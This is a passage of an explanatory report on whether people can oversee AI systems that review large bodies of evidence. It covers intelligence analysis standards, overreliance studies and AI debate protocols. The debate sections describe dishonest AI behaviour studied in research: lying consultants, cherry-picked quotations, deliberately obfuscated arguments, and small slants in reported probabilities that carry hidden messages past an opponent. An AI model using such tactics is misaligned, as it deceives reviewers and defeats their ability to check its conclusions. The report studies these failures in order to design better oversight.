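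Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), adds rules for the agencies' own AI systems. Staff remain accountable for conclusions they reach with AI and must be able to challenge or reject its recommendations. Agencies must tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational needs prevent it. Where relevant, agencies must design their AI so that staff can follow Directives 203 and 206.

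The rules may change. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* lists all four documents under a notice that officials are reviewing intelligence policies for compliance with "Executive direction". A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the agencies to buy AI faster (Collins, 2026, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*). The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has said that the agency can't wait for a risk-free approach (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

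### Can AI meet the standards?

McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, worked out what a generative AI tool would have to do to meet two of the nine standards, separating information from judgment and weighing alternatives. In his example, a surveillance team watches a suspected spy who drives through red lights, goes the wrong way down a one-way street and then stops at the roadside. The tool should report those facts before it describes the driving as evasive, and cite a source on how people evade surveillance. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, it should revise its conclusions. It should also explain why the evidence, assumptions or reasoning made each alternative explanation less persuasive.

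McMahon thought that AI tools might well manage this but reported no test. Current models can certainly produce a report with the right headings, but the material under those headings may be inadequate, because models often cite passages that support only part of a claim. He also wants tools to meet a federal standard that requires explanations to correctly reflect how the system produced its output. This is harder still, because a model can write from memory and attach a matching citation afterwards.

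An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, makes the more optimistic case that AI can now test conclusions against competing hypotheses at scale, which has always taken analysts a lot of time. Such help is attractive because there is so much data. One agency alone was taking in 70,000 new data points per second in 2023. The article recommends extending the standards to cover the data an AI used, the prompts and the reasons for choosing the model, and building the standards into the tools.

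In the heater case, the advantage could be large. A person might compare two explanations against forty records, whereas an AI could compare ten explanations against all million records and list those that fit each explanation badly. It would still need to identify which records were independent. An AI that counted Curveball's almost 100 reports as separate evidence would have found strong support for mobile laboratories. If it had grouped them by original source, it would have found one man and a few weak supporting sources, perhaps sooner than a human analyst. But more computing could not have recovered a German official's doubts from reports that omitted them.

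The case against AI is that its fluent text can conceal such weaknesses, because readers may take clear prose and a confident tone as signs of careful work. McMahon's test requires a judgment to be plausible, but language models can write a plausible paragraph from almost any evidence. The AI may also choose weak alternative explanations that are easy to dismiss. Analysts who all use the same model may start to favour the same explanations, which would remove some of the disagreement that the standards try to preserve.

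McMahon proposes adding to Directive 203 that analysts using generative AI "must rely on their own, independent judgment" and explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. This would keep analysts responsible for their conclusions, because they couldn't defend them by pointing to the AI. But when only the AI has read all the evidence, an analyst's judgment can't be fully independent, because it starts from facts the AI selected. McMahon also notes that analysts may not know when software has already filtered their data, so they might be unable to disclose the filtering.

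### Do the standards make judgments more accurate?

Agencies must evaluate their reports against the standards in Directive 203. An evaluator can see whether a report describes its sources and discusses alternatives, but it may take years to learn whether the report was right. Accuracy is only one of the nine standards, so a wrong report can still do well on the other eight. McMahon cites earlier work by Welton Chang that distinguishes between following the standards and analytic performance. The Cipher Brief article warns that tradecraft could become "performative", a bureaucratic exercise with little connection to the agencies' mission.

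The standards' effect is hard to measure because they apply to all the agencies, which leaves no obvious comparison group. But agencies can check their probability estimates. If analysts call 100 events "likely", between 55 and 80 should happen. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them very accurate overall, though the analysts tended to be less certain than their record justified. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that written standards caused the accuracy.

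In *analysis of competing hypotheses*, one recommended method, an analyst lists several explanations and rates how well each piece of evidence fits each one. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the method with others from the same group who had not. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then combining the estimates of several analysts, cut the average error by 61%.

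The experiment was small and tested one technique on an artificial problem, so it doesn't refute Directive 203. But it weakens the assumption that listing alternatives makes the final judgment more accurate, and filling in a larger table of hypotheses might not make an AI's judgment more accurate either. The strongest argument for the standards is that they help reviewers check a judgment, for example by showing that a conclusion depends on one repair shop.

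The manufacturer could test the AI's accuracy directly on smaller questions. Before technicians open 200 returned heaters, the AI could estimate the probability that each has a damaged cord. If it gives 70% for fifty of them, about thirty-five of those fifty should have damaged cords. If only twenty do, the manufacturer would have good reason to distrust the word "likely" in the AI's recall report.

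## Do people catch errors when a machine has chosen the evidence?

Citations, source descriptions and probability terms protect the head of product safety only if they help them notice when the AI is wrong. Researchers test this by looking for *overreliance*, where a reviewer accepts a wrong AI recommendation on a question they would have got right alone. Their results differ widely. In some experiments hardly anyone looked at a source, and in one most people opened every document they were offered.

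### A trial with real court files

The most realistic test concerns default judgments, which a court can grant when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so usually only the court looks for faults in the claim. The county's Superior Court handles as many as 30,000 requests for such judgments a year. Its research attorneys must check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements, and they spend about four minutes on it.

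*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to companies that buy old debts. It found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected first.

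They then built an assistant that checks a case file against seven requirements, such as whether the company sued before the legal deadline. It recommends an answer for each, with a short explanation tied to quotations that software has located in the file. The reviewer can click on a quotation to see it highlighted on the original page.

In one experiment, 66 law students trained for 80 minutes and then reviewed real cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The students were randomly split into two groups, and only one group saw an AI assistant's recommendations. The case files averaged about 55 pages, and both groups could open all of them. The analysis covers 204 case reviews per group.

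With the assistant, the students' average accuracy on a requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points, and the time they spent on it fell by 25.9%, from about 49 seconds to 37. They saved the most time when they would otherwise have had to search many pages for a particular fact.

Accuracy includes both rejecting defective cases and passing valid ones, and the two improved by different amounts:

| Defect | Reviews with the defect | Caught without AI | Caught with AI | Valid cases passed without AI | Valid cases passed with AI |
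|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should prevent judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% | 82% | 91% |
| Should reduce the sum | 18 | 61% | 94% | 93% | 91% |
| Needs correction first | 44 | 86% | 89% | 69% | 82% |

The published rates imply that students made about 90 wrong decisions on individual requirements with the assistant and about 165 without it, out of 1,428 in each group. Missed defects fell only from 22 to 14, so about nine tenths of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Six of the eight extra defects students caught with the assistant concerned the same requirement, that the company must not ask for more in its final request than in its original complaint.

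Worledge and colleagues warn that there were too few defects to support firm conclusions about catching them. In the first row of the table, the change from 73% to 82% reflects a difference of one review. The trial is good evidence that the assistant saved time and stopped students from rejecting sound cases, but much weaker evidence that it helped them find defects.

### When the assistant was wrong

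The assistant's recommendations were right about 93% of the time. Students who used it caught most of its mistakes but showed signs of relying on it too much. On the questions it got wrong, students who had never seen its advice tended to do slightly better than those who had. Still, the students gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors.

Students with the assistant were right about 94% of the time, barely more often than the assistant alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. The assistant made about 104 mistakes, so correcting more than half of them should have left students with at most 52. They made about 90 in total, so they must also have overruled correct advice roughly forty times, which offset most of their corrections.

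Three features of the trial may have affected the result. Court staff have more experience than the students but less than half the time. The students without AI worked from an explicit checklist, which court staff don't normally use and which may have made the students more accurate. Everyone used the assistant in a single session, so the trial can't show whether people stop checking after months of mostly good advice. They might also stop using the advice. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Megan Stevenson in which the effect of risk scores on judges' decisions faded over time. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court.

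### Citations that nobody opens

A citation can increase trust without anyone reading the source. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) invited 303 people to ask a chatbot anything they liked and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, some saw one per answer and others saw five. For part of the group, the citations were random links taken from other people's questions.

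People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, although valid citations had a larger effect. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. The researchers found the "valid" links by searching the web for pages that matched the chatbot's finished answer. People therefore trusted answers more because of sources that had played no part in producing them.

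In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants checked the citations on only 9.8% of the answers that had any. "Checking" meant holding the mouse over a number to see the web address, so participants must have read the cited pages even less often. They gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues favour the explanation that people check answers they already doubt, but the experiment can't rule out that checking lowered trust by exposing bad citations. It also didn't record whether the answers were true, so it shows how citations affect trust but not whether people trusted false answers.

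Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, did control whether the answers were true. They gave 308 people eight hard trivia questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI called Theta answered each question and was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

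| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources were more useful because they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers. People agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself. In one contradictory explanation, Theta answered "yes" to the Brazil question and then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

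Not all of this agreement is overreliance in the strict sense. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of people answered correctly without help, so many participants would have been wrong anyway.

People clicked on a source in only 22% to 28% of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. More careful people may click more, which could explain part of the gap. Most of those who clicked still gave the wrong answer, although the linked pages were mostly accurate.

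### Evidence beside the claim

People looked at far more of the evidence in Warren, Shklovski and colleagues' *Show me the evidence* (2026) than in the earlier studies it cites. In the 2026 study, 208 people reviewed an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, half of which the AI had judged wrongly. The two documents behind each verdict were on the same screen, and participants could open each with one click. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In the earlier studies, between 10% and 28% had clicked on links.

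Their main explanation is that putting the evidence beside the claim makes the claim easier to check. That is plausible, but they didn't test it directly, because no group had to follow links. They also suggest that fact-checking may have felt more serious than trivia, and that explanations which mentioned the documents may have prompted people to look at them.

Participants used the AI's verdict 35.7% of the time when it was wrong and 73.4% of the time when it was right. The rate for wrong verdicts was 39.5% among people shown an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% among those shown an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and 35.5% among those shown neither. These differences were not statistically significant.

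The 35.7% can't be compared directly with the much worse rates for trivia, because participants chose between using the AI's verdict and "do more research" rather than between "true" and "false". Anyone in doubt could choose research without penalty, and participants did so for about a quarter of the correct verdicts. The head of product safety has only two weeks and can't keep asking for more research.

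Opening the documents also did not guarantee that people caught errors. In the group without explanations, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups, yet all three groups accepted wrong verdicts at similar rates. The explanations may have given people some of what they would otherwise have learned from the documents. Many people may also have opened the documents without reading them closely.

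Many participants complained that the documents didn't name their sources. Some judged a document's credibility by whether it contained statistics. Readers who do the same could trust a heater report full of precise counts even if the AI had counted the wrong records.

### Highlighting and summaries

How an AI presents its help can matter as much as whether it helps at all. Nielsen and colleagues asked 206 law students to read three legal complaints and answer detailed questions about them. Each student had a one-sentence AI summary, highlighting, both, or neither. The highlighting was darkest on the words that had most influenced the AI's summary.

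Highlighting alone cut the time by about 30% with no measurable loss of quality. The summary alone changed nothing, and the two together saved less time than highlighting alone. One summary read "Defendant wrongfully attempted to collect a debt", with a few more details. That didn't help a student who needed to find the state where the debt collector had an address for service.

In a parallel study with the same participants, Nielsen and colleagues found that students divided their time between the sections of a complaint in the same way with or without highlighting, which suggests that highlighting didn't make them neglect the rest of the page. This is encouraging for a report that links each sentence to a highlighted repair record. But the researchers used only complaints for which two attorneys had judged the AI's summary fit to publish, so the experiment didn't test whether people would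 notice bad output.

### Why the results differ

The experiments that measured how people responded to wrong advice varied in several ways at once:

| Study | AI advice that was wrong | How to check it | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 50% | Follow links to websites | 68% with sources, 77% with sources and an explanation |
| Warren and colleagues | 50% | Open two documents on the same screen | 36% |
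| Worledge and colleagues | About 7% | Open a highlighted page of the file | Less than half |

The pattern fits the idea that people catch more errors when checking is easy, but doesn't prove it, because the tasks, participants and choices also differed. The idea would explain why the court assistant helped most with facts such as a payment date, which takes a long time to find in 55 pages but only a few seconds to confirm once the reader has the right page. The manufacturer could easily use the same design. If each of the forty quotations in the report linked to the original repair note, and each note took thirty seconds to read, the head of product safety could check them all in twenty minutes.

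People probably check an AI's work less when it makes fewer errors, an effect that short experiments hide. Someone who checks an AI that is wrong half the time soon finds a mistake and has a reason to keep checking. If one in 20 of the heater report's citations were wrong, a reviewer who opened five at random would have about a 77% chance of finding no errors, and might then stop. People also get less practice at catching errors when the AI is more accurate.

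Expertise is the hardest factor to judge, because none of these experiments compared experts with novices. The trivia players knew little about the questions and had been told not to search the web, whereas the law students knew what a valid claim required and had a list of things to look for. An engineer might similarly notice that a scorch mark in a repair note didn't fit a cord fault, but couldn't work out from a knowledge of heaters how many unread records mention an extension lead.

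### Lawyers with more evidence than they can review

Public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, already face the same problem as the head of product safety. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 current or former defenders and one investigator for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* Most said that reviewing evidence was among their most time-consuming tasks and that they often couldn't go through everything. One had a case with more than 100,000 records, many of them duplicates. Another described receiving twelve hours of video, perhaps ten of which had nothing to do with the crime.

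Sixteen of the 17 wanted AI to help them make sense of such material, and all 17 insisted that a person must verify its output. Those two wishes are hard to reconcile. A defender can easily confirm what the AI found by searching its transcript for a word and playing the recording at that point, but would have to watch the rest to learn whether the AI missed something. Cheong and colleagues point out that checking the citations in a legal motion might take two hours, while checking whether an AI has flagged the right events in 200 hours of video is "an entirely different burden."

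Some defenders said they would use AI for a first pass and still watch the recordings themselves as a case progressed. One doubted that everyone would do this and wanted regulation to require human checks, because people short of time would be tempted to accept the output unchecked. These are opinions from a small group, most of whom had never used AI professionally, so we can't tell from them how often defenders would check. Their comments do show that a rule requiring verification can be impossible to follow when the amount of evidence is large enough.

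### Testing people on evidence they cannot see

None of these experiments put people in that position. The law students could open the whole complaint or case file, and the fact-checkers could open both documents behind the verdict. The AI saved them effort, but they didn't need it to find out what the evidence contained.

People in these studies could also use the documents to detect the AI's errors. In the trivia experiment, the linked pages tended to be accurate, so people who read them could discover that Theta was wrong. In the fact-checking study, people became suspicious when an explanation didn't match its document. But if the heater AI leaves out the 300 records about extension leads, nothing in the forty it cites will contradict its report.

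Easier checking might even make this reviewer worse off. In the trivia experiment, people who agreed or disagreed with a wrong answer rated their confidence at 4.92 out of 7 on average when the answer was unsupported and 5.43 when it came with sources. A reviewer who has confirmed forty genuine quotations could likewise become more confident in a conclusion that the missing records would overturn. Warren and colleagues warn that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive, and that people may be less able to detect it in longer or more complex documents.

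Studies of other kinds of selection give some reason for concern. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study greatly overestimated how much their searches had found, and the receivers in Farina and colleagues' games were not sceptical enough. Neither study involved an AI that argued for a conclusion from real records. In some research on AI debate, the judges can't read the full text, but a second AI can point out what the first has omitted.

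*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages that the researchers had planted errors in. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions, and roughly the same share of the factual errors. Noticing that a message lacks one fact is easier than noticing that a report lacks a whole class of records.

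AI checkers tend to miss omissions. Fox and colleagues gave eight versions of an AI checker the transcript of a medical consultation and pairs of notes in which one note had a single flaw. The checkers scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was something added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Detection improved when the AI first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the two versions of this method still caught only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions.

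The manufacturer could test its own reviewers before relying on them, using an old case in which it now knows that extension leads were to blame. One group of engineers would receive an AI report and forty records, including some about extension leads. A second group would receive a report and forty records that all attributed the damage to the cord. Each group could open all of its records but no others. If the second group approved the recall more often and with equal confidence, checking citations would not have protected them. A third group could receive the one-sided report and a random sample of the heat-damage records, which would show whether people change their minds when a sample contradicts a persuasive account.

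## Does it help to have a second AI argue the other side?

The head of product safety could read forty genuine quotations about overheated cords without learning that 300 other records blame an extension lead. A second AI that has read the same million records, and that wins only if the reviewer rejects the recall, would have good reason to present those 300. In this arrangement, called *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Debate depends on it being harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

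Unlike an opponent in a lawsuit, a second AI inside the company can open the records that the first AI's search excluded, but it has to do its own reading. If it saw only the forty cited records, it would know no more about the extension leads than the reviewer does.

### When competition brings out the truth

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a sophisticated, well-informed decision maker may not need competition, because they can often work out what a single party's silence means. For an unsophisticated or poorly informed one, competition isn't generally enough.

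Adding a second AI is enough to bring out the truth if, whatever the truth is, at least one of the AIs wants it known, a condition that Gentzkow and Kamenica restate. Suppose the heater has a danger score from 1 to 5, and two AIs both know it and can prove it. One favours a recall and wants the reviewer's estimate to be high, while the other opposes a recall and wants it to be low. A naive reviewer assumes the score is 3 unless someone proves otherwise. If it is really 4 or 5, the first AI will prove it, and if it is 1 or 2, the second will. The reviewer ends up with the right score without having to interpret silence, which people often do badly. If both AIs wanted a recall, neither would reveal a low score.

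The condition is harder to meet with a million repair records because no single document proves the score. The opponent has to find the evidence that helps its case, and the reviewer has to understand that evidence.

### A debate about the heater

Suppose both AIs can search the whole database, and software marks each quotation as verified if it matches the record exactly. The reviewer ignores any quotation without the mark.

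The AI that favours a recall begins with the 600 records that list the cord as the cause, and quotes a technician who found one scorched where it enters the heater. The opposing AI replies that another 300 records list an extension lead as the cause, and quotes three of them. It also points out that the first AI cut short a verified quotation. The words "cord overheated" come from a note that reads "customer says cord overheated, could not reproduce".

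The AI accepts that the 300 records exist but denies that extension leads explain the other 600. The opponent suggests that technicians blamed the cord without asking how the customer had plugged in the heater. In response, the AI lists 150 of those 600 records, each with a technician's note that the heater was plugged straight into the wall.

The reviewer can now check the AI's claim by reading 30 of the 150 records, picked at random by software, which takes half an hour. If all 30 match the claim, the rule of three implies that no more than about 10% of the entries are likely to be wrong, so at least 135 cords probably overheated without an extension lead. The reviewer has then read fewer than 40 records to learn about the extension leads and rule them out as the whole explanation, but still has to decide whether the overheating justifies a recall.

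### Judges who could not read the text

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) put judges in much the same position as this reviewer. Each judge had to choose between two answers to a hard question about a science fiction story that the judge couldn't read. Two debaters who had read the story defended one answer each and could reveal short quotations that the judge knew to be verbatim. Many of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

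Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used stories from the same collection but had AI systems do the arguing. Software checked the AI systems' quotations, and the researchers told the judges to trust only the verified ones.

| Study | Who argued | Who judged | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | – |
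| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | – |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | AI | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Debate didn't help judges when GPT-4 did the arguing in the 2023 study, partly because GPT-4 argued poorly. It quoted far less of the story than people did and often repeated itself. It was also worse at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 60% of the time when a human consultant did. Consultancy therefore looks safer with an AI that lies badly than with one that lies well. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern. When they selected the AI's most persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies.

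The judges' mistakes show how debate counters selective evidence. In 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong judgment, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent can quote that evidence. But in 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong judgment, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence when it was needed. In 25% of those debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. The manufacturer could prevent that by requiring at least two rounds.

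Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story and the judge would have no way to tell. They leave open whether debate works with much more evidence. Their stories had a median length of about 7,000 tokens, and the heater collection is more than 10,000 times as long. The human debates revealed an average of 3.5% of the story, and the same share of the heater collection would be 35,000 records. A debater can know a short story thoroughly, but an AI searching a million records might never find the 300 that would win it the argument.

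### When nothing is hidden from the judge

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on nine kinds of question. In three of them, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the others, which included mathematics and logic, the judge could see everything. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, throughout. When the article was hidden, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than when answering alone, though judges did better still when they could read the article. When nothing was hidden, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone.

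Much of debate's benefit therefore seems to come from showing the judge evidence the judge hasn't seen. This makes it useful to a reviewer whose main problem is having too many records to read. Debate will probably help less with the last step, deciding whether 135 overheated cords justify a recall.

Kenton and colleagues also studied cases in which the AI argued for the answer it had chosen, which is closer to how a real adviser works. Judges found the AI equally convincing whether it was right or wrong when it argued unopposed. Adding an opponent helped them catch far more of its mistakes but also led them to reject more of its correct answers. An opponent could likewise persuade the reviewer to reject a recall that was needed.

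In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic is useful. One model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, a second copy of it (the critic) agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three of five pairs of models, adding the critic raised the judge's F1 score, averaged over right and wrong solutions, by 7 to 16 points. In the other two, it had no effect. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a human reviewer can choose to check a critic's claims.

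A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant effect when they cut debates from three rounds to one. The manufacturer might therefore get most of the benefit from one written critique, which would be cheaper than a full debate. In the heater example, though, the AI produced its list of 150 records only after the opponent challenged it, so a debate about a large collection may need more rounds than one about a short story or a puzzle.

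In *disagreement resolution*, the AIs cooperate to find the *crux*, the premise or step that causes them to disagree, and may change their answers. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 620 expert-level questions where two models had given different answers and one was right. Weak AI judges scored 62.1% with disagreement resolution, 57.0% after reading two independent opinions, and 49.2% after a debate, which is about the same as guessing between the two answers.

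However, always following the stronger model would have scored 64.6%. The two models nearly always ended up agreeing, and the judges accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so they had almost no effect on the outcome. In some of these cases both models had settled on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap". The method also assumes that both AIs are honest, so it would offer little protection against one that was trying to get a recall. The reviewer could still borrow the idea of a crux by requiring the two opponents to state exactly where they disagree.

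### Judges with opinions of their own

A reviewer may already have a view, especially if senior managers favour a recall. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after hearing from AI advisers. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 sessions in which two AIs debated the claim, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 sessions in which a single AI consultant argued one side. When the consultant wrongly contradicted participants who had been right, they still gave the right answer only 49.3% of the time.

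Debate raised accuracy by about seven points both for people with mainstream beliefs and for sceptics. Its advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for the mainstream group and a statistically insignificant 4.7 points for the sceptics. AI judges told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs scored 78.5% after a debate, higher than the human judges.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, are less optimistic about AI judges. In five experiments, they tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, and arranged for about half in each to start with a false belief about the topic. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

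The percentages imply that about 92 people judged debates and 80 judged consultancies. The rise in the debate group was statistically significant, but the final nine-point gap between the groups could easily be due to chance. Combining several people's judgments after a debate, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Having people discuss the debate together did not improve accuracy. The manufacturer could therefore ask three engineers to judge the debate separately and combine their answers, instead of holding a meeting.

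The results for AI judges were more mixed than the title suggests. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% after debates, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, while GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%. When the researchers gave the judges true or false beliefs to start from, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly. An AI judge's performance probably depends on the model, so a company that wants to replace its human reviewer would have to test the model it plans to use.

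### Checking one step of a long argument

Irving, Christiano and Amodei imagined a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in which one AI claims that the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729. The judge doesn't have to read the proof, because the debaters can narrow the dispute until it concerns one simple inference. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) turns this idea into an exact procedure called cross-examination:

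1. One AI writes out every step of a computation.
2. The opponent either accepts it or points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, using only the earlier steps on which it depends.

If the final result is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, so a capable opponent can always find one to challenge.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge has to read. Suppose the computation consists of *s* simple logical operations with two inputs each. The judge needs at most

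log₂(*s*) + 3 bits.

It takes log₂(*s*) bits to read which of the *s* operations the opponent has challenged, one bit to read its claimed output and two to read its inputs. For a million operations, the total is about 23 bits, and doubling the number of operations adds one more. Any problem that debate can decide efficiently can provably be decided by reading a logarithmic number of bits.

The manufacturer could use cross-examination to check the count of 600 overheating cases, which no quotation can confirm. The AI would publish a ledger with one line per record, showing the record's label and the running total. If the count were wrong, at least one line would contain a wrong label or an addition error, and the opposing AI could point to it. The reviewer would then need to open only one record.

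This is too strict if taken literally, because one wrong label would refute a claim that exactly 600 records describe overheating without affecting the case for a recall. The AI could instead claim that at least 550 of the 600 do. The opponent would then have to list more than 50 mislabelled records to refute the claim, and the reviewer could check a random sample of that list.

The method assumes that everyone agrees on a procedure leading from the records to the answer, and that a person can check each step. Counting records fits, but deciding whether to recall a heater doesn't, because there is no agreed formula for weighing burns against cost. The theory also treats human judgment as an *oracle*, a source that answers any individual question put to it. Real people, however, disagree about whether "smelled burning" describes an overheated cord. The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive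 Debate* (2026) also relies on an oracle, though it is designed to use it as little as possible.

The opponent must also be able to find the mistake. A dishonest AI might build an argument with so many steps that an honest opponent can tell something is wrong but not where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a protocol in which the honest side can win with about as much computation as the dishonest side. The protocol works only if the argument is stable, meaning roughly that its conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the estimated probabilities of its steps.

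### True evidence with a slant

Even if a debate reaches the right verdict, the winner may have chosen its true statements to suggest something else as well. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of an AI that correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe. Many facts would prove this, and the AI picks the ones that hint at neglected maintenance, although nobody asked who was to blame.

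One analysis covers a version of cross-examination in which the AI reports a probability at each step and the opponent can challenge any report that is too far from the truth. The AI can shift every report slightly in one direction to convey a hidden message. If the shift is small enough, the opponent can't challenge any single report, and the verdict hardly changes. But the information conveyed grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where Δ is the size of the shift and *T* is the number of steps, until the message is clear.

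This result measures what a reader could infer from the debate, not whether anyone would be misled, so it supports a narrower claim than the bridge example does. Hu and colleagues' experiments with rumours are better evidence that true statements can mislead.

Holland and colleagues partly remedy this by letting the opponent also challenge the average error over several steps. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average but a consistent slant doesn't, so the opponent can challenge a much smaller slant. Over 100 steps, the threshold is a tenth of that for a single step, but the judge must then check all 100. The remedy works on numerical reports, and Holland and colleagues don't show that it would catch a slanted choice of repair notes.

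In the recall debate, the AI might be right about the cord but cite mostly heaters with cords from one supplier, leading the reviewer to blame that supplier. The opponent is arguing against a recall, and defending the supplier may not help its case. The reviewer's best protection is to treat the debate as settling only the question the two AIs argued about. Before acting against the supplier, the company could hold another debate in which one AI is assigned to defend the supplier.

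### What neither side can show

Evidence comes out in a debate only if one of the AIs notices it and has a reason to mention it. Carro and colleagues used two copies of one model as debaters, which would probably misread the same records in the same way. If neither AI can read some handwritten notes, or both soften customers' complaints about fumes, the reviewer will hear a debate without learning what those records contain. Hearing both sides might even make the reviewer more confident that nothing is missing.

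Using models from two companies, with separate search tools, should help to the extent that their errors differ. But the models in Jiang and colleagues' study came from different companies and still fell into agreement traps. A random sample of the evidence is a better check because it doesn't depend on either AI's search.

Debate also works poorly when the answer depends on many weak signals. Suppose 1,000 records each independently raise the odds of a defect by 1%. Together they multiply the odds by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. But if one side quotes forty of them, those forty multiply the odds by only about 1.5, and the opponent could probably find forty others that point weakly the other way. A reviewer who compared the two sets of quotations would reasonably call the debate a draw.

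The AIs would have to argue over a count or a statistical analysis instead. If the signal is something people can define, such as damp weather on the day of the failure, the opponent can challenge each step of the analysis. But if the AI formed its view from a thousand faint clues and can't say which ones, the opponent has no particular step to challenge.

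## Can the evidence be condensed into claims a person can judge?

In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI alignment researcher Beth Barnes gives another example of a debate that depends on many weak clues. One debater says that energy arguments have solved more physics problems than force arguments. The other says the opposite, and both can cite only long experience. Barnes suggests going through all the data once and recording the lessons in a form that people can inspect, so that debaters can refer to that record later.

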